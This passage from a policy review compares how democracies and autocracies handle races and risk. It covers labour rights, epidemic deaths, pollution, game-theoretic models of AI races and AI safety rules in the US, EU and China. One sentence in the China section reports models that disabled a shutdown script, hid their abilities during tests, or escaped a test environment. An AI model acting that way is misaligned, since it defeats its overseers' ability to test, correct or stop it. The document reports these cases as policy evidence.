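*Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022) re-examined whether competition between exporters leads to a race to the bottom in labour rights. It counted countries as close competitors if they sold similar products, and gave more weight to those that exported more. It looked only at cases where competitors' labour rights had got worse, since improvements elsewhere cannot show whether there is a race to the bottom.

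They found no race in either of two datasets, one covering 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and the other 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. The first estimate was 0.004, with a standard error six times as large, and the second was slightly negative. They also found no "regulatory chill", in which competition stops countries from raising their standards.

Davies and Vadlamannati were interested in competition for foreign investment, which Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi did not test, so the two studies do not flatly contradict each other. But the first dataset uses Mosley's scores for the same years, and whether a race appears in it seems to depend on how researchers define a competitor and handle shared trends. The evidence for a race to the bottom in labour rights is therefore weak.

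Neither study compares democracies with autocracies directly. Davies and Vadlamannati found better labour rights in more democratic countries, but they divided their sample by income, region and existing standards, not by regime. Among Asian countries, labour rights moved in the opposite direction from those of competitors, but this result disappeared when they left out China and India. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi repeated their analysis without the democracies and again found no sign that countries undercut one another's labour rights to win export markets.

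### Deaths in epidemics

Epidemics test whether autocracies' ability to act quickly saves lives in an emergency. The V-Dem working paper *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths* (McMann and Tisch, 2021) used a database of 1,490 epidemics between 1900 and 2019, about a third of them cholera. It left out COVID-19 because the death counts were not final.

They estimated that the most democratic countries would have about 70% fewer deaths per epidemic than the most autocratic, 19 instead of 67. The size of the gap depends on the controls used. The percentages in the table are calculated from their estimates, and all three analyses also control for population and region.

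| Other controls | Epidemics analysed | Fewer deaths at the democratic end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,235 | 86% |
| Share of people living in cities | 1,221 | 70% |
| Share in cities, public health spending | 782 | 49% |

McMann and Tisch prefer the middle figure. Democracy itself may lead countries to spend more on health, so holding spending equal would hide part of democracies' advantage. That is reasonable, but rich countries also spend more on health, and the middle analysis has no direct measure of income. The 49% estimate is also only weakly statistically significant. Liberal democracies account for 43 of the 1,221 epidemics, so the estimate for the most democratic countries relies heavily on the pattern among less democratic ones.

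Poor reporting could bias the result in either direction. If autocracies report too few deaths in the epidemics they admit to, the true gap is larger than 70%. But if they hide small outbreaks completely, only their worst epidemics enter the database, and the measured gap is too large. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy each have three outbreaks, which kill 5, 20 and 200 people. The democracy reports all three, an average of 75 deaths. The autocracy hides the two small ones and reports only 150 of the 200 deaths in the third, so its average is twice the democracy's even though the outbreaks were equally deadly.

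McMann and Tisch did not test for this. They did find the same pattern in epidemics after 1988, when the data improved, but better data collection cannot recover outbreaks that a government conceals. In 2003, for example, Chinese officials understated the number of SARS cases in Beijing until a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, exposed the undercount. The 70% figure is therefore best read as evidence that democracies do better, though the size of their advantage is uncertain.

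Fair elections and strong legislatures and courts were each associated with fewer deaths, while freedom of expression and freedom of association made no significant difference. McMann and Tisch suggest that people can use these freedoms to spread false information or resist health measures. Differences in reporting could also explain this result, since a free press may save lives but lead officials to count more of the deaths.

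They argue that democracies have an advantage because epidemics need quick action by executives, and elections and courts keep those executives working for the public. They do not expect the same advantage for slower problems such as economic inequality, where voters disagree about the goal and legislatures have to act. Pollution resembles inequality in both respects. Unlike pollution, an epidemic is also rarely a side effect of something the government wants. The 70% is therefore better evidence of how well governments protect people than of how much harm they will accept for the sake of an industry.

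### Strategic industries

These studies provide the least evidence about the industries in which governments have most reason to accept harm, because almost none of them separates strategic industries from the rest of the economy. A national total for sulphur dioxide combines steelworks and power stations with household stoves, and the standard pollution databases do not include substances such as the iodine-131 released at Hanford. When a government keeps a plant's releases secret, they are also missing from the statistics.

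Kammerlander's 2022 study comes closest, because it divides emissions by sector. It splits the world into squares about 48 km across at the equator and follows them from 1992 to 2013, for nearly 1.3 million observations. It uses night-time light seen from satellites as a proxy for economic activity. A one-standard-deviation increase in light was associated with an increase of a third of a standard deviation in carbon dioxide. The effect was about half as large in democracies, and in autocracies it was at least twice the democratic figure.

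Growth was more polluting in autocracies for nine of the ten pollutants, all except ammonia. In democracies, emissions of nine pollutants eventually levelled off or fell as night-time lights grew brighter. In autocracies they did not, and emissions of five pollutants rose at an increasing rate. Kammerlander and Schulze had also found that rising income added less pollution in more democratic countries for six of their eleven pollutants. Democracies may therefore limit pollution better as they grow, even if they are not cleaner on average.

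The gap between regimes came almost entirely from industry, energy and transport, with no difference in farming or homes. This is the best statistical support for the claim that autocracies accept more pollution for the sake of industries they care about, since governments treat steel and electricity as strategic more often than they do household heating. But the sectors are broad, and industry includes toy factories as well as arms plants.

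The emissions data come from an inventory that estimates emissions from fuel use and production, then divides national totals among map squares using the locations of power stations, roads and people. The local figures are therefore less independent of national ones than the number of squares suggests. China's rapid growth probably also strongly influences the results for autocracies, and some of the factories behind that growth made goods for consumers in democracies.

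## 2016–2026: Models and experiments on AI races

Researchers can learn little about strategic industries from cross-country statistics, and frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time) is too new to have a long record. They have therefore turned to game theory, in which they specify what each competitor in a race wants, can do and knows, then work out what each would choose. The results depend heavily on these assumptions, but the method shows which assumption a conclusion depends on.

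Few of these models mention regime type. It could still affect how much weight a government gives to a disaster, how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster (its enmity), or how much it can find out about a rival that hides its progress.

### A leader, a laggard and the chance of disaster

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, which ranges from 0, when a team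 doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the laggard, since that is the chance that its AI works. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the laggard then gets 1 − e. Undercutting doesn't pay as long as

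s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level s of D/e, capped at 1. With a lead D of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% at e = 1, 50% at e = 0.4 and zero at e = 0.2 or below. In the middle case the leader chooses s = 0.5. The laggard could win with a safety level of 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3, but staying behind is worth the same (0.5 × 0.6), so it has no reason to try. The leader wins the race in every case, and it cuts corners only because the laggard could cut corners to overtake it.

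A smaller lead makes this worse. At e = 0.4, halving the lead to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk of disaster. If two teams are bitter enemies (e = 1) and each team's capability could lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the chance of disaster at 42% when both capabilities are public and 33% when each team knows only its own. The chance is zero when neither team knows even its own capability, because a team that could be far ahead or far behind gains too little by skimping on safety.

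### Decisive races and frustrated laggards

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) make the winner partly a matter of luck, because in real research the better team sometimes loses. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely, and measure decisiveness with a number m. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 5 and 88% at m = 20. Risk generally rises with m, because skipping a precaution then improves a team's odds of winning more.

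In this version, public knowledge of capabilities leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' worked example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. They expect m to be low early in a technology's life, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. Openness about progress might therefore make an AI race safer at the start but more dangerous near the end.

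*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time. Two states gradually learn more about a technology, and in each period they can deploy it or wait. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, while one that has drawn level can be cautious because it has a good chance of winning with a version it understands. The dangerous competitor is the one in between, which can win only by deploying something it does not yet understand. So if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the race becomes safer when the laggard catches up.

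Stafford and colleagues' result is the opposite of that in the older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where a neck-and-neck race is the most dangerous kind. The results differ because in Stafford and colleagues' model a state that catches up also learns how to make the same technology safer, whereas in the older model capability only makes winning easier.

Safety research can also backfire. In one example with low enmity (e = 0.3), both states always deploy their most powerful version if each deployment carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, both hold back until they are level, and then use a more cautious version. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both to deploy their most powerful version, making a disaster more likely overall. Greater enmity never lowers the risk in this model, but changes in most of the other parameters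 can raise or lower it.

### When restraint pays

Racing can also be rational for each competitor when it is irrational for the group. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. (This is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not the selectorate theorist.) Each firm puts a larger share into speed when more firms are in the race. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing although they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

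Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Below the critical number of firms, extra resources can make the race safer, because some of the money goes into safety, but above that number they make it more dangerous. The result would be the same if all the firms were in one democracy.

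*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents an extreme case of this logic. In its model, the catastrophe appears identically in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. The size of the catastrophe therefore deters no one, and a government that cared deeply about its citizens would race exactly as hard as one that did not.

Whether this is right depends on whether a state's own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that it does. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Pausing slows a state down but makes its AI safe if it still gets there first. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. C is the harm from losing control divided by the benefit of a safe win. The table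 applies the paper's formulas to equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if each trusts the other, otherwise both race |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, even if the other would race |

Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize for winning also lowers them. If one state leads by 0.2, the leader pauses once C passes about 1.4, whatever its rival does, but the laggard keeps racing to overtake the paused leader until C reaches about 3.6.

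Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe that losing control of AI would be very harmful, and cite opinion polls, expert statements and the safety institutes that governments began founding in 2023. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies. It is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders think, and a moratorium would need both the United States and China.

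They also treat the choice as a single decision, which rules out punishing a rival later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of it. "Pacing" means going no faster than safety knowledge allows. If getting ahead of safety knowledge carries a low risk, the firms race. If the risk is high, racing forever is no longer stable but pacing is. At intermediate risk both are stable, and a firm cannot bring about the better outcome alone, because slowing down against a rival that never slows only gives up the lead.

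Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Fear of starting an endless race is enough to make each side hold back, even without altruism, as long as each notices fairly soon when the other speeds up.

### An experiment with human players

These models don't show how people behave. To study that, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company. Their game grew out of earlier theory such as *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe developers pay a cost and move more slowly, and only unsafe developers risk a disaster.

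In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and earned 1 point, or 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. Unsafe moved a player 1.5 steps and earned 2.4 points, or 2 if the opponent also chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead then won 100 points, or the players split the points if they were level.

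Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% cap faced a 30% risk.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted less Unsafe play under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but they found no difference. Participants' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe play either. The researchers added the 10% cap later because their theory implied a stronger contrast there.

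The opponent's last move mattered most. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do so were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.61). Race position also mattered, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead cut the odds of Unsafe play by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. For a participant who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, each step ahead was estimated to raise the odds of Unsafe play slightly. The evidence that participants copied their opponents is therefore stronger than the evidence for the fear of falling behind in the paper's title.

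Both results came from exploratory analysis, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as cause and effect. Players also risked only their own winnings and could not hurt anyone outside the game, so the experiment cannot show how much harm people will impose on others to win. Still, players matched their opponents' recklessness even when it was personally costly, which is consistent with how the United States and the Soviet Union spurred each other's plutonium production.

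AI players are a poor substitute for people in these experiments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) tested seven language models on the same game. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded very differently to their opponents. Some could state the rules but failed to track the score, and rewording the response options without changing the game could change their choices.

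### Carelessness, enmity and secrecy

Emery-Xu and colleagues are unusual in modelling regime type explicitly. They assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster, and show that a race becomes more dangerous as competitors care less on average. In their model, a democracy also chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting. The assumption that democracies care more draws on research about military casualties, and may not hold for a secret programme, as Hanford showed.

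The formula D/e can be extended to compare carelessness with enmity. If the laggard counts only a share w of the loss from a disaster, while the leader counts all of it, the same steps as before give a maximum safety level of wD/e. Halving w therefore has the same effect as doubling e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.4, a laggard that counts half the loss lowers the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. A laggard that counts the full loss would have the same effect if e were 0.8.

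Only the laggard's values appear in that formula. A careless leader with a careful laggard behind it is no more dangerous than a careful leader, because any leader that cares at all about avoiding disaster will adopt as much safety as the laggard allows. A careless autocracy therefore does the most damage when it is behind, by making the democracy in front lower its own standards. If luck could make the leader lose, the leader's values would matter too.

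Carelessness also matters less when the disaster is huge. In the moratorium model, suppose losing control is ten times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 10). A government that counts only a fifth of that harm acts as if C were 2, which is enough for it to keep a pause if it trusts its rival to do the same. A government that counts only a tenth would race.

Enmity can lead even a careful government to take greater risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but some worry remained when the project tested the bomb in July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States would have accepted less risk if its rival had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany. That is plausible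 for the project's early years, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so momentum or the war with Japan must explain the decision to go ahead with it.

The highest values of enmity are probably unrealistic. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. Its model treats the two as equally bad, and the paper adds that correcting this could make cheating on an agreement more tempting, since the race that followed would be less frightening. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, stronger rivalry can make pacing easier to sustain. If the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, pacing is stable once that risk reaches (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of a firm's top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's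 own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. With g = 0.5 and α = 2, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. The threshold falls because rivals who hurt each other more gain less from racing side by side, so they give up less by slowing down together.

Enmity therefore raises the risk in a race that ends with one decisive choice, but it can support restraint between rivals that see and answer each other's moves. Secrecy is very important because it delays that answer. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep their newest models hidden inside the company for a time. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheater can build before its rival responds. At moderate risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, while at high risk it can survive any delay. If the Soviet biological weapons programme is a guide,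 an autocracy can hide its progress for longer than a democracy.

A closed rival can also look stronger than it is. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame this mistake for a dangerous American build-up. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, while they had 40. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after the error was known, and secrecy can explain only its start.

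Enmity looks like the most dangerous of these three routes if AI is a race to a single finish line. Fear in the trailing country is then enough to lower safety in both, and democracies are as prone to fear as autocracies. If the race is long and agreements are possible, hidden progress is the bigger threat. A careless rival matters most if it is close behind and thinks a disaster would be modest.

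### What the models assume away

In most of these models, a disaster harms the competitors themselves, which gives them a reason to prevent it. The villagers along the Techa had no such protection, because the officials who ordered the dumping did not drink the water. These models represent that kind of externality only as a low weight that competitors place on harm. The models are therefore better suited to studying loss of control than accidents, pollution and misuse that could harm outsiders even as an AI programme succeeds.

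These models also treat each state or firm as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues admit that real policy comes from many people with their own interests, and that an American president also has to win an election. Regime type largely concerns what happens inside a state, such as who can find out about a policy and who can object to it, so a model without domestic politics leaves out most of the ways regime type could affect a race.

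In most of the models, competitors also agree on how likely a disaster is, but real governments do not. A government that puts the risk at 1% will race in conditions where one that puts it at 15% would pause, even if both value human life equally. An outsider could easily conclude, wrongly, that the first government cares less about human life.

Models of AI races usually assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption, they found more risk, because each state then bears part of the danger from its rival's carelessness and gains less from its own care. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also relaxes it and finds that pausing can become the only stable outcome when the danger is high enough. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let states trade away safety a little at a time, as a government might by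 quietly trimming its testing by a week. In the essay, states can only race or pause, and a state that races adds to the danger even if it loses.

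## 2023–2026: AI safety rules in the United States, the European Union and China

Governments regulate AI safety through laws, executive orders and guidance, some of which companies are free to ignore, whereas models of AI races assume that a government picks a level of safety. The rules that the United States, the European Union and China have written since 2023 can be compared by what a developer must do before releasing a model, who can stop the model, what happens after a breach, and which harms the rules cover.

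### The United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 drew on a Cold War law about defence production. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any public model had used, and to share their safety test results. The order covered models that might help people make biological or nuclear weapons, help them carry out cyberattacks, or evade human control. It did not give officials the power to stop a release.

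President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. That July, his administration wrote in its AI Action Plan that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" (quoted in Kraus, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, 2025). The plan kept some government testing for national security risks, but companies could decline to take part.

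California then passed its own law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models above the same 10²⁶ threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company could still comply by publishing a weak plan and following it, and the state cannot block a release. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

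Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to ban state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. The administration has since opposed some state laws in court. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms.

By the spring of 2026, new models with advanced hacking skills had partly changed the administration's mind. On 21 May Trump was due to sign an order on early government access to such models, but he cancelled the signing. He told reporters, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of the American lead (Fortune, 2026). Twelve days later he signed a weaker version. It asks companies for 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*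 (2026).

The order relies on a classified test of hacking ability, which the Treasury designs with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may choose to offer the government early access, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The text also rules out interpreting early access as a licensing requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026). The new test covers fewer harms than Biden's order, which also covered weapons and loss of control, but it has the advantage of selecting models by what they can do rather than by how much computing went into them.

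In mid-September, Congress was far from agreeing on any AI law and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and the vice president used the occasion to praise working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

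By October the government had taken a harsher tone. A new task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The president's position had changed considerably in seven months, but a company could still ignore all of these federal measures without breaking the law.

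Three proposals in Congress would change that. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but nobody could release an advanced model without approval.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and officials could limit how fast capabilities grow.

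All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws alone. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues also say MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, companies may already treat early access as close to an approval. They have reason to stay on good terms with the government, which is also a customer. In May 2026 eight AI companies agreed to put their systems on the military's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

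### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since February 2025 it has banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, carries systemic risk. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following an official code of practice, which lists four risks to assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

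The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order their withdrawal, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. The Act applies to any model sold in the EU, including those from American and Chinese developers.

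Another part of the Act covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police. Companies will have to check such systems for errors and bias, let people oversee them and keep records. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The official reasons included unfinished technical standards and the burden on European companies.

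European governments were already worried about competition before the AI Act was finished. Kraus recounts that France had proposed covering general-purpose models, but within 18 months it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation, so that European companies could "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". By then France had a promising AI company, Mistral. One of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that the Act could kill it. The Trump administration also lobbied against the Act, but France changed course before Trump returned to office. In 2025 the Commission also withdrew a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

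The EU kept its duties for developers of frontier AI, so the postponement mostly affected people who apply for jobs, loans or benefits. Harm to these applicants resembles pollution from older industries more than loss of control over AI does, because it falls on outsiders and leaves the developer unharmed.

### China

China had binding rules for generative AI before either the United States or the EU. Since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a generative service capable of influencing opinion. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. A technical standard published in 2024 sets out the test. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, draws 1,000 at random, and passes if at least 90% of the service's answers are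 acceptable. The 31 risks include political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, but not loss of control.

China's regulator softened its generative AI rules before they took effect. A draft from April 2023 covered models still in development and required content to be true and accurate. The final version, three months later, exempts models not offered to the public and requires companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Chinese companies were then trying to catch up with ChatGPT. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that Chinese AI regulation is deliberately lenient so that domestic firms can compete.

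Since September 2025, China has also required companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Enforcement of AI rules has intensified in 2026, driven partly by labelling, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds the law's first mention of AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to improving risk monitoring, but gives developers no specific new duty to test for dangerous capabilities. It also raises the maximum fine for serious network security breaches to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

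China's government addresses frontier risk mostly in guidance. A September 2024 framework raised the possibility that AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Under guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

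In September 2026, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under China's internet regulator, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real external systems. Its preface raises the possibility that self-improving AI could exceed human foresight and control. Yet the framework's opening principles make promoting AI innovation the "first priority", while also committing to give development and safety equal weight.

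The framework is voluntary. In an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. Such guidance probably counts for more in China than a voluntary pledge does in the United States, because Chinese companies need the same regulator's approval for their public services.

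China's testing for frontier risk is also at an early stage. In February 2026 a state research academy added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark. But according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the tests the academy announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the expanded benchmark, and it publishes results without naming the models. The newsletter also considers it unclear whether China will pass a general AI law.

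### Which rules bind

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| | United States (federal) | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | Nothing binding, up to 30 days' early access if the company agrees | Publish a risk plan and a report on the model | Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Pass a security assessment and register, for services open to the public |
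| **Who can stop a model** | Nobody under an AI law | Nobody under SB 53 | European Commission | Internet regulator |
| **After a breach** | No penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Suspension, and fines under other laws |
| **Harms covered** | Mainly hacking | Catastrophes | Weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation, with bias and unsafe products to follow from December 2027 | Forbidden content, discrimination and privacy, with loss of control only in guidance |

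The rules of the two democracies, the United States and the European Union, differ from each other at least as much as either's differ from China's. A Chinese developer must satisfy a regulator before releasing a chatbot to the public, whereas an American developer who sells only at home needs no federal permission. The EU has the strictest binding rules on frontier risk. The rules now in force therefore contradict the common claim that China would race ahead without rules while the United States restricted itself.

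China's strict rules mainly protect the state. Content that could mobilise people against the government threatens the leaders directly, and they have made the rules on it binding. Loss of control of AI systems could also threaten them, but they have so far left it to guidance. Perhaps they consider it more distant, or do not want to slow companies that are trying to catch up. The registration system already includes tests for content, and it would let them add or drop tests for loss of control at short notice.

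The rules in all three jurisdictions are also weakest where AI is most strategic. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, and the Chinese rules of 2023 do not cover models used only inside a company. The American military is putting frontier models on classified networks, where outsiders can't see what goes wrong. Britain similarly exempted the Windscale nuclear site from its new inspectorate in 1959.

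There is some evidence of a race to the bottom. The United States repealed an order while citing its lead over China, China softened a draft while its companies were behind American ones, and the EU postponed duties partly for the sake of its own companies. Kraus adds that the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, did not use the word "safety" in their 2025 statement on AI. But each government also had domestic reasons, including lobbying and unfinished standards, and some of the pressure on Europe came from another democracy, the United States. A race to the bottom alone would also not explain why both the American and Chinese governments paid more attention to loss of control and hacking in 2026, while models were visibly getting more dangerous.

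### The argument for deregulating to win

Supporters of lighter rules broadly argue that AI will decide which country is strongest and that China is close behind. In their view, safety rules would slow American companies while leaving Chinese ones free, and a country that wins can write good rules afterwards from a position of strength. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2026, credits the American lead partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". At a summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and said restrictions would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

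Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, sums up this reasoning as "win first, tidy up later". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, and argues that deregulation fails even by that standard. The reply has three parts:

- **Leads do not last.** The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety gets only a brief advantage in return.
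- **Rules cost little speed.** Clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and companies report that good governance streamlines their work.
- **Deregulation harms security.** It leaves disinformation and hacking tools unchecked, makes biological weapons easier to build, and pushes countries to deploy very powerful systems that they cannot control.

The claim about leads is strong if progress continues at an ordinary pace, but weaker if the race has an end point, because a lead of a few months could then be decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive near the end, and AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. A 2% gap also gives a worried official a reason to hurry, since even a short delay could let China take the lead.

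The weakest part of Abiri's argument is the evidence that rules do little to slow AI development. It includes a pilot by an American standards agency in which 67% of participants said a voluntary risk framework had streamlined their processes, but companies that volunteer for a framework are likely to be the ones that find it useful. Another study found that financial start-ups raised about 15% more money after entering a regulatory "sandbox", but sandboxes often relax some rules while companies test products under supervision. Abiri also cites 80% growth in European AI investment, but most of the AI Act was not yet in force at the time. None of this measures how long a safety rule would delay a frontier model. Industry complaints helped to kill the stricter American draft in May 2026, so some companies evidently thought the rules would burden them, although companies often exaggerate such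 burdens.

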